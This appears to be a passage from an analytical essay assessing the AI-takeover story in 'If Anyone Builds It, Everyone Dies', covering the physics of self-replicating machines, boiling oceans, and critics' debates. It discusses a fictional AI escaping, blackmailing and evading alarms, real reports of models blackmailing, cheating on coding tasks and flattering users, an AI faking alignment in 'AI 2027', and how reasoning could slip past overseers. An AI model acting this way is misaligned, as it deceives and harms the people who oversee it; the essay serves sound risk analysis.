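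The factories also have to spread. Freitas calculates that wind would take about a month to carry them around the world from a single place, but only six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced places. Sable, which already runs the world's machines, could easily arrange to release them from that many places.

### Heat, dust and detection

Machines that eat living things get energy from their food, so they need not wait for sunlight. Their problem is waste heat. A planet at a steady temperature radiates as much power as it receives and generates, which gives

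4πR²εσT⁴ = P(sunlight) + P(waste heat),

where R is the Earth's radius, T its surface temperature in kelvins, σ a constant of physics and ε a number just below 1 for a dark surface. Freitas used this to work out how long the last doubling must take if the Earth is to stay below a given temperature. The answer depends heavily on how efficient the machines are. Drexler thought that the energy cost might in theory fall to a thousandth of the usual figure, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this.

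| Surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 million joules per kilogram | Last doubling at 0.1 million joules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C (about 4 °C of warming) | about 20 months | about 14 hours |
| 27 °C | about 4 months | about 3 hours |
| 100 °C | about 12 days | about 17 minutes |

Freitas also considered machines that float in the air, take their carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. Heat hardly limits these machines, because they use energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway. He calculated that they would block 1% of the sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after 2.0 days, which leaves about three and a half hours to respond. After that, the machines would shade one another and the available sunlight would limit how fast they multiply, so they would need another 72 days to use up the rest of the carbon in the air.

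On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares cite Freitas on machines that would black out the sky in under three days "while also consuming the entire biosphere". This combines two of his scenarios. The blackout takes two days and uses carbon from the air. Consuming the biosphere takes about 20 months if the machines limit warming to 4 °C, and less if they let the planet get hotter. Either scenario would kill anyone who depends on crops.

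Yudkowsky and Soares correct Freitas in a footnote on the same page. He gave each floating machine a graphite shield against ultraviolet light because Drexler had assumed, to be cautious, that a single radiation strike would disable a machine, an assumption Yudkowsky and Soares say was false. The shield makes up about 99% of the machine's mass, and without it Freitas's own formula gives a blackout in about eleven hours. Some of his other assumptions may err in the opposite direction, so they treat his result as neither an upper nor a lower bound on the time. They write that it might take three hours or thirty days, but "almost surely not three years". The limits in the table come from waste heat, so removing the shield does not change them.

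Freitas concluded that people could detect fast machines by their heat and would have time to act against slow ones. He proposed watching the Earth from satellites with infrared cameras, and he designed a defence against the floating machines. A million sites would each launch 88 kilograms of tiny robots, which would spread a net across the whole sky and sweep the air in a day. These measures require people who have nanotechnology as good as the attacker's and are free to use it. "Ascension" has no such people, so nobody could act on the warning.

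### Boiling the oceans

Heat also explains why Sable boils the oceans. If its whole surface were at 100 °C, the Earth could shed only about 3.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of waste heat, roughly twice the power of the sunlight it receives. Sable's fusion plants produce more than that, and the seawater absorbs the rest.

Freitas puts the mass of the oceans at 1.36 × 10²¹ kilograms. Each kilogram takes 4,200 joules to warm by one degree, and most seawater starts at about 4 °C. Turning a kilogram of boiling water into steam takes another 2.26 million joules. The total is

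1.36 × 10²¹ × (4,200 × 96 + 2.26 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules,

or about 650 years of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Boiling the oceans in one year takes about 1.15 × 10²⁰ watts, some 300 times what the planet could radiate at that temperature. The result is rough, because the steam would raise the pressure at the surface to about 260 times its present level if it all stayed in the air, and water boils at a higher temperature under pressure.

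Sable would have plenty of fuel for this. Fusing hydrogen with a kilogram of natural boron releases about 6 × 10¹³ joules, so Sable would need about 6 × 10¹³ kilograms of boron. Seawater contains about 4.5 milligrams of boron per kilogram, so the oceans hold about 6 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, a hundred times as much.

The obstacle is the reactor, because hydrogen and boron fuse in useful amounts only at more than a billion degrees, roughly ten times as hot as the easiest fusion fuel needs to be. At that temperature, the fuel radiates energy away nearly as fast as fusion replaces it. Sable's finely arranged magnetic coils are supposed to solve this problem, but nobody has shown that they could.

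### Taking the Earth apart

Pulling a planet to pieces means lifting every part of it away from all the others against gravity. For a ball of mass M and radius R with the same density throughout, this takes

3GM² ÷ 5R ≈ 2.2 × 10³² joules

in the Earth's case, where G is the gravitational constant. The true figure is about a tenth higher because the Earth's core is dense. This is some 40 million years of the Earth's sunlight, but only about a week of the Sun's whole output. All the boron in the sea would supply less than a five-hundredth of it. Sable would therefore need something like a Dyson swarm before it could finish dismantling the planet, or else a great deal of fuel from elsewhere.

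*Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* argues that tiny machines could not dismantle planets even if they worked perfectly. A machine needs particular elements in particular proportions, which planets do not supply. Rocky planets are mostly iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium, with only a small fraction of a percent of carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen, so machines like those Sable builds from the air would soon run out of material. The builder could design different machines for different planets, but a machine suited to Mars's average composition might still land on a plain, many kilometres wide, of almost nothing but silicon and oxygen. Moving the right elements around would require roads, trucks and large factories, so most of the work would no longer be microscopic.

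The second objection is that the machines would get too little energy to dismantle a planet quickly. Rock contains almost no chemical fuel, and fusion reactors may not work at microscopic size, which leaves sunlight. Mercury gets the most of any planet, about 9,000 watts per square metre, and breaking a kilogram of rock into its elements takes about 10 million joules. Even if the Sun were always overhead and the machines wasted no energy, they would need 39 days to get through one metre of rock and about a quarter of a million years to reach Mercury's centre. Lifting the pieces into space would take more energy still. The essay concludes that a Dyson swarm would take at least several centuries and more probably many millennia.

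A reader replied that few people expect tiny machines to do everything. In the reader's view, the tiny machines would multiply quickly at first and then build larger ones, which would do most of the digging and hauling and would not need to copy themselves. The essay's author largely agreed. This picture is also closer to "Ascension", where Sable has fusion plants and solar collectors as well as microscopic factories.

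The same reader thought heat was the harder problem, and the author agreed. If the AI took the Earth apart in a thousand years and wasted only a tenth of the energy, the waste heat alone would come to about 1.4 million watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, enough to keep the surface at about 2,200 kelvins. Sapphire softens at 2,070 kelvins, which Freitas considered close to the limit for any reasonable machine. The AI would have to carry the heat away to enormous radiators or take longer. A delay of a few thousand years would matter little to an AI that plans to cross the universe, and it would make no difference to humans, who would have died when the oceans boiled.

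### How long development would take

Physics can show that a technology is possible without showing how soon anyone could build it. *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, published by the research group Epoch AI in July 2026, points out that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AIs might become but far less about how difficult particular inventions would be. Ajeya Cotra, for example, expects molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two of superhuman AIs starting to develop their own successors. Such a forecast assumes that the main obstacle today is a shortage of brilliant workers.

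Epoch AI proposes a way to estimate how quickly AIs could develop a given technology. Researchers would define the technology exactly and state their assumptions about the AIs, such as how many there are, how fast they think and what equipment they can use. They would then estimate how long those AIs would take to develop it, or what resources they would need. Nobody has to model a superintelligence, because if a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could develop nanotechnology in a few years, much smarter ones could too. If they could not, people who disagree about the future would at least know which abilities to argue about.

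This kind of forecasting has sometimes worked. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples to make the point and that a full list of attempts might look much worse.

Damon Binder made the only public estimate found of how fast replicating machines could multiply. He designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour, and found that it could double in a matter of weeks. At one doubling a month, humanity's present power use would grow to match the Sun's output in under four years, although nobody has shown that such growth could continue in space. Nobody has made a similar estimate for neo-ribosomes, so the week that Sable takes is a guess, as is any critic's figure of ten years or a hundred.

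## Reviewers' judgements of the story as evidence

Most reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* judged the Sable story as a whole, and some mentioned it only to make a point about the book. Few asked how fast Sable's factories could multiply or how much heat the Earth could shed. Their opinions can't settle what a real superintelligence would do, but several reviewers found weak steps in the story, and we can check whether "Ascension" depends on them.

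### A story in place of evidence

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, object to the amount of fiction in the book. They point out that Sable's story takes up one of the book's three parts and that most of the other chapters open with a parable. They had expected evidence that AIs trained by current methods have alien motives. In the chapter that argues for this, they found about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI called Mink, and effectively no research on real AIs.

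Barnett and colleagues also think the theory behind the stories is impossible to test. If it predicts nothing about weaker AIs, people could find out whether it is true only by building a superintelligence. One of their examples is a parable from the book's online appendix, in which people try to enslave young dragons. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to argue that slow progress would not save anyone, because the dragons will roast their owners once grown, however long that takes. Barnett and colleagues answer that, because dragons don't exist, nobody knows whether slow-growing ones would be easier to tame.

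S.K., who answered the essay passage by passage on the forum LessWrong, thinks it misunderstands the purpose of the Sable story. Chapters 7 to 9 explore how a superintelligence might win, and other chapters argue that it would want to and that nobody has solved alignment. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that "there's no empirical evidence" is a poor answer to an argument about what a future machine would logically do. Barnett and colleagues also argue from imaginary cases, describing generations of genetically enhanced humans to show that a dangerous ability could arrive gradually enough for people to correct their mistakes.

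An invented case can show that something is possible or bring out an assumption that readers had not noticed, but it can't show how often the thing would happen, because the writer chooses the ending. "Ascension" makes it easy to see how an industry could kill everyone as a side effect, but it gives no reason to think a real AI would build that industry.

The early part of the story is easier to test than the end, because researchers can look for similar behaviour in real models. Yudkowsky and Soares list examples in their online appendix, including a Claude model that attempted blackmail, another that cheated on coding tasks, and a ChatGPT update that made the model flatter its users. Barnett and colleagues reply that these failings are human and rare. S.K. gives the counterexample of an obsession with spirals, which appeared in several models and which no human motive seems to explain.

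This disagreement matters more for Chapter 9, "Ascension", than for the takeover. An AI with human-like ambitions might well seize power, and S.K. remarks that human drives did not stop Germans from supporting the Nazis. But people who seize power usually want subjects or admirers, and "Ascension" requires an AI that wants neither. If Barnett and colleagues are right about motives, that chapter is the least believable part of the story.

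Barnett and colleagues also note that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. S.K. answers that no existing model could survive without people, so one that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying. This is fair, but it would explain away any amount of good behaviour before a takeover, which is what Barnett and colleagues mean by unfalsifiable.

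In The Atlantic, Adam Becker objects to the book's effect on its readers. Religion News Service quotes his view that people who predict doom from superintelligence "serve the same interests" as those who expect it to solve every problem. This could be true even if the prediction of doom were correct, so it doesn't count against the story. It is also an odd charge against two authors who want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence.

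### The takeoff dispute

Clara Collier worries about AI takeover herself, but in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review for the magazine Asterisk, she complains that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction and never defends it. She thinks the argument needs fast takeoff, because if AIs improve steadily, researchers can learn from the failures of weak ones before they meet a strong one, and humanity gets more than one try. Collier also makes fun of Sable's "tiny molecular machines with the strength of diamond", which she calls a Yudkowsky classic, and ends the review by comparing the strength of his beliefs to that of the machines.

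Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, answers mainly by pointing out the order of events in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). Sable can't improve itself much until humanity has already lost, and molecular machines play no part in the takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares arranged the plot this way to show that their argument needs neither. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who recommends the book, overstates the point when he writes in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the AI in the story never undergoes an intelligence explosion. It undergoes one in Chapter 9, when nobody is left who could interfere.

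In a comment under Harms's post, Collier agreed that she had put the point too strongly. She still thinks the story relies on a sudden jump, but places it in Chapter 7, when Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight" with the ability and the desire to escape. Other commenters disputed this. The book mentions that AIs had been thinking since 2024 about how to avoid retraining. Sable's new abilities come from advances that Galvanic's engineers made, and one commenter compared these with the several large changes between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

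Collier replied that if Sable only does more of what earlier models did, Galvanic should be able to learn something about how to contain it from the methods that worked on those models. If Sable is too different for that, she said, Yudkowsky and Soares need to explain why such a jump is likely. She quoted a passage in which Sable's thoughts turn into something like a new language and an alarm that should have gone off stays silent. The book calls Galvanic's safeguards "clever tricks" and Sable's abilities deep, but she thinks it gives no argument for these descriptions.

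Harms had already answered part of this by comparing the problem to deflecting an asteroid on course for the Earth. If there were time for only one attempt, engineers' experience with earlier spacecraft would be relevant, but it wouldn't give them a second try. Similarly, experience with weak AIs could be useful but not enough. Collier replied that the comparison assumes a sharp line between AIs that can take over the world and AIs that can't. She expects a wide range in between, where AIs outperform human experts but still can't defeat everyone, and where much depends on how people respond. The biologists she consulted doubted that an AI could do the bioengineering in such stories without many slow experiments.

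In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), Buck Shlegeris likewise expects many chances to reduce the risk before anyone builds a superintelligence. Mowshowitz complains that Shlegeris never says how he expects the world to have changed by then.

Harms and Collier moved closer to agreement. Harms accepted that the book doesn't prove that everyone would certainly die, and Collier said she would agree with a book claiming an unacceptably high chance of it. AI progress has sped up since they wrote, though METR's findings at Anthropic include nothing as sudden as Sable's one night at Galvanic.

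This dispute weakens Chapter 9 less than it weakens Chapter 7. If Sable took thirty years to become a superintelligence, rather than getting there quickly, the people in the story would live longer but would be no better able to stop it. Collier's objection matters to "Ascension" mainly because it makes events less likely to get that far.

### Why the copies cooperate

Collier also asked why every copy of Sable should stay on the same side throughout the takeover. Copies of a program don't automatically cooperate. Two copies of Stockfish will play to beat each other, because each is trying to win for its own colour. But two copies of Sable that both wanted the world arranged in the same way would have less reason to fight, because it wouldn't matter which of them arranged it. They could still disagree about the best plan, and a copy that had learned different things might come to want something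 different.

Passages that AI in Context collected from the book suggest that Yudkowsky and Soares thought about this. During the overnight run, Sable's 200,000 processors work more like brains that share their memories than like a crowd of people talking. Galvanic later trains a smaller model to imitate Sable, and Sable breaks in and replaces that model's weights with ones it prefers. When Sable builds versions of itself that are cleverer in a narrow field, it damages them so that they follow orders.

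These precautions make cooperation more believable but don't guarantee it. The swarm of agents in the Hugging Face incident, some of which sacrificed themselves for the group, shows that real AIs can work together to a surprising degree, at least briefly. After the interpretability breakthrough in Chapter 9, Sable could presumably inspect its copies as well as its successors, so Collier's question is hardest to answer for the three years before then.

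### Strangeness and the comparison with AI 2027

Some reviewers found the story hard to take seriously. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* calls it a "near-future sci-fi scenario" and describes the book's argument as urgent but not well developed. The blogger Scott Alexander, who recommends the book, wrote that the story sounds like "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". He wasn't sure whether to blame the writing or the authors' assumptions.

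Raymond Arnold (2025), in *The title is reasonable*, quotes Alexander's verdict and asks what he expected from a story about a superintelligence. Arnold argues that every view of the future is strange, because either very long-running trends stop for no clear reason, or they continue and lead somewhere nobody's intuitions prepare them for. He adds that the takeover depends only on technologies that have some existing example. This is a good defence of Chapters 7 and 8. It works less well for "Ascension", because cells are an example of tiny factories but nobody has made one as strong as diamond.

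Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a story about superintelligence, so he can't simply dislike such stories. A team led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published it in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research. In one of its two endings, an AI pretends to be aligned until it no longer needs people, then kills them. Inference Magazine's article, also titled *AI 2027*, suggests that the story can be read as a forecast or as speculative fiction, and recommends reading it both ways.

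The two stories differ most in how the AI gains power. In *AI 2027*, people give it power because they want the economic benefits and fear losing a race with China. Sable has to steal, persuade and spread a plague, because Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to show that it could win without such help. Mowshowitz reports that several readers found this the most absurd part of the story, since they expect people to put AI in charge without any plague. Some of the drama that Alexander disliked therefore comes from making Sable's task harder.

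A commenter under Arnold's post gave more specific reasons for finding *AI 2027* more believable. Galvanic is impressed when Sable proves modest theorems, although Sable could already prove the Riemann hypothesis. Galvanic seems to run no serious tests of Sable's abilities before releasing it, and no other company's AI does anything important. The commenter also argued that engineers would normally find a clumsy version of a new technique before a powerful one, which would give them some warning. The commenter roughly placed Sable's story among the 15% of futures with the most sudden jumps, and *AI 2027* among the top 35%. Arnold answered that Sable's story has no date, so a jump that looks enormous today might fit the trend if it came ten years from now.

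None of these reasons is specific to Chapter 9. *AI 2027* also ends with an AI that makes itself far smarter, builds on the scale of the Sun and heads for the stars, so the difference in believability comes from how the AI gains power. Collier sees another difference, which is that humanity loses in *AI 2027* because people make understandable mistakes when they could have chosen differently. In its other ending they do slow down, and humanity survives. Harms finds that ending unrealistic, but it is a detailed story that ends well, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares invite their critics to write.

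Kelsey Piper never found it implausible that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (The Argument, 2025), she compares people trying to contain a superintelligence to five-year-olds planning a cookie raid. Her children are amazed that she can work out what happened from superglue on the floor, superglue on a child's hands and an empty place in the garage. Even a perfect plan would need people to carry it out, and she doubts they would. She also comes close to endorsing how people die in "Ascension", since she finds it convincing that most things an AI might do on a large scale would kill people as a side effect, for example by using up the oxygen or producing too much waste heat.

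But Piper thinks the weakest part of the book's argument is the claim that a laboratory might produce a superintelligence overnight. In her review, she guessed that companies would build AIs that were superhuman in some ways and not in others. She would probably accept most of Chapter 9 as a description of what an indifferent superintelligence could do, while doubting that anyone is about to build one.

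How strange an idea sounds also changes with time. Fortune (2026) reports that talk of human extinction from AI, which politicians long avoided, has reached the mainstream of American politics. Discussion by senators does not make the idea more likely to be true than it was when only researchers discussed it.

### What detail does to probability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, gives a more precise reason to distrust the story. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, he sums up his advice as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." His full review, which Mowshowitz quotes, criticises the book for stories that "multiply out improbabilities". The AI must decide to make biological weapons, blackmail everyone in its way, have the blackmail succeed, and escape the notice of the authorities. Each step might be possible, but the combination is very unlikely.

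Suppose a takeover has five steps: the AI escapes, raises money, sabotages its rivals, cripples human resistance and replaces human workers. The story describes one method for each step, and each method has an even chance of working if the earlier steps succeeded. The chance that everything goes as described is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%.

If we add the detail that the plague starts in San Francisco, and give that a one-in-ten chance, the probability of the exact story drops to about 0.3%. The takeover is as likely as before, since the AI could have started the plague somewhere else. Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, even when it makes the story easier to imagine.

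Mowshowitz replies that Sable doesn't depend on one method at each step. It prepares backups and expects some of its moves to fail. Arnold makes the same point: where human precautions would rule out some options, the book lists others, and Sable often tries all of them. Suppose it has three methods for each step, each with an even chance of working whatever happens to the others. It fails at a step only if all three fail, so its chance of completing the takeover is

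(1 − 0.5³)⁵ = 0.875⁵ ≈ 51%.

Backups help less if failures attract attention. If Sable tries its methods one at a time, and each failure gives people a one-in-five chance of discovering Sable and shutting it down, its chance of passing a step falls from 87.5% to 78%. Its chance of passing all five falls to about 29%. If all three methods at each step would fail for the same reason, the backups are useless and the chance of passing all five is 3% again.

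These numbers are invented, but they help show where the reviewers disagree. Marcus expects people to unite and fight back ruthlessly once they know an AI has turned on them, so every failure would be dangerous for the AI. Mowshowitz doesn't believe anyone would turn off the data centres at the first sign of trouble, even if no AI were working to prevent it. We can't use the story to tell which of them is right, because Yudkowsky and Soares made up its characters' reactions too.

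"Ascension" describes several ways that people might die, so its ending depends much less on any one machine than the detail about magnetic coils might suggest. If fusion turned out to be impractical, for example, solar collectors could still destroy the crops. But none of these routes would kill everyone if the AI wanted to keep people alive and acted on it, so listing more of them does nothing to answer Greenblatt's argument that sparing humanity would take few resources.

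### A retelling with fewer special abilities

AI in Context in effect tested some of the book's details when it turned the story into a 40-minute video. It removed or replaced several of Sable's abilities, partly to save time and partly to make Sable more like existing models, but kept the outcome.

| | Sable in the book | Sable in the video |
|---|---|---|
| How it reasons | In strings of 16,384 numbers | In tokens, the pieces of text that ordinary language models use |
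| How it runs | As one mind across 200,000 processors | As many separate copies |
| How it changes itself | By repeating useful thoughts so that Galvanic's next round of training strengthens them | By adjusting its own weights |
| Long-term memory | Yes | Left out |

The video's makers say they wanted to show that a dangerous situation doesn't necessarily require a major breakthrough in how AIs are built. The video offers limited support for this, because it removes Sable's most unusual features without leaving an obvious hole in the plot. Doubting that anyone will invent those features is therefore not yet a reason to feel safe.

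The video's story isn't necessarily more probable than the book's. Leaving out the long-term memory removes a condition, which can only make the story more probable, but most of the other changes replace one condition with another. For example, the video's Sable runs as many separate copies with no single mind to coordinate them, so Collier's question about cooperation is harder to answer for the video than for the book.

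Reasoning in text also gives Galvanic a better chance of noticing what Sable is planning. One commenter who debated Collier thought a model could still escape notice while reasoning in plain English. For example, if the model developed a sense of humour, an overseer that took everything literally might miss its sarcasm. That is possible, but engineers can look for hidden meanings in English text much more easily than in strings of 16,384 numbers.
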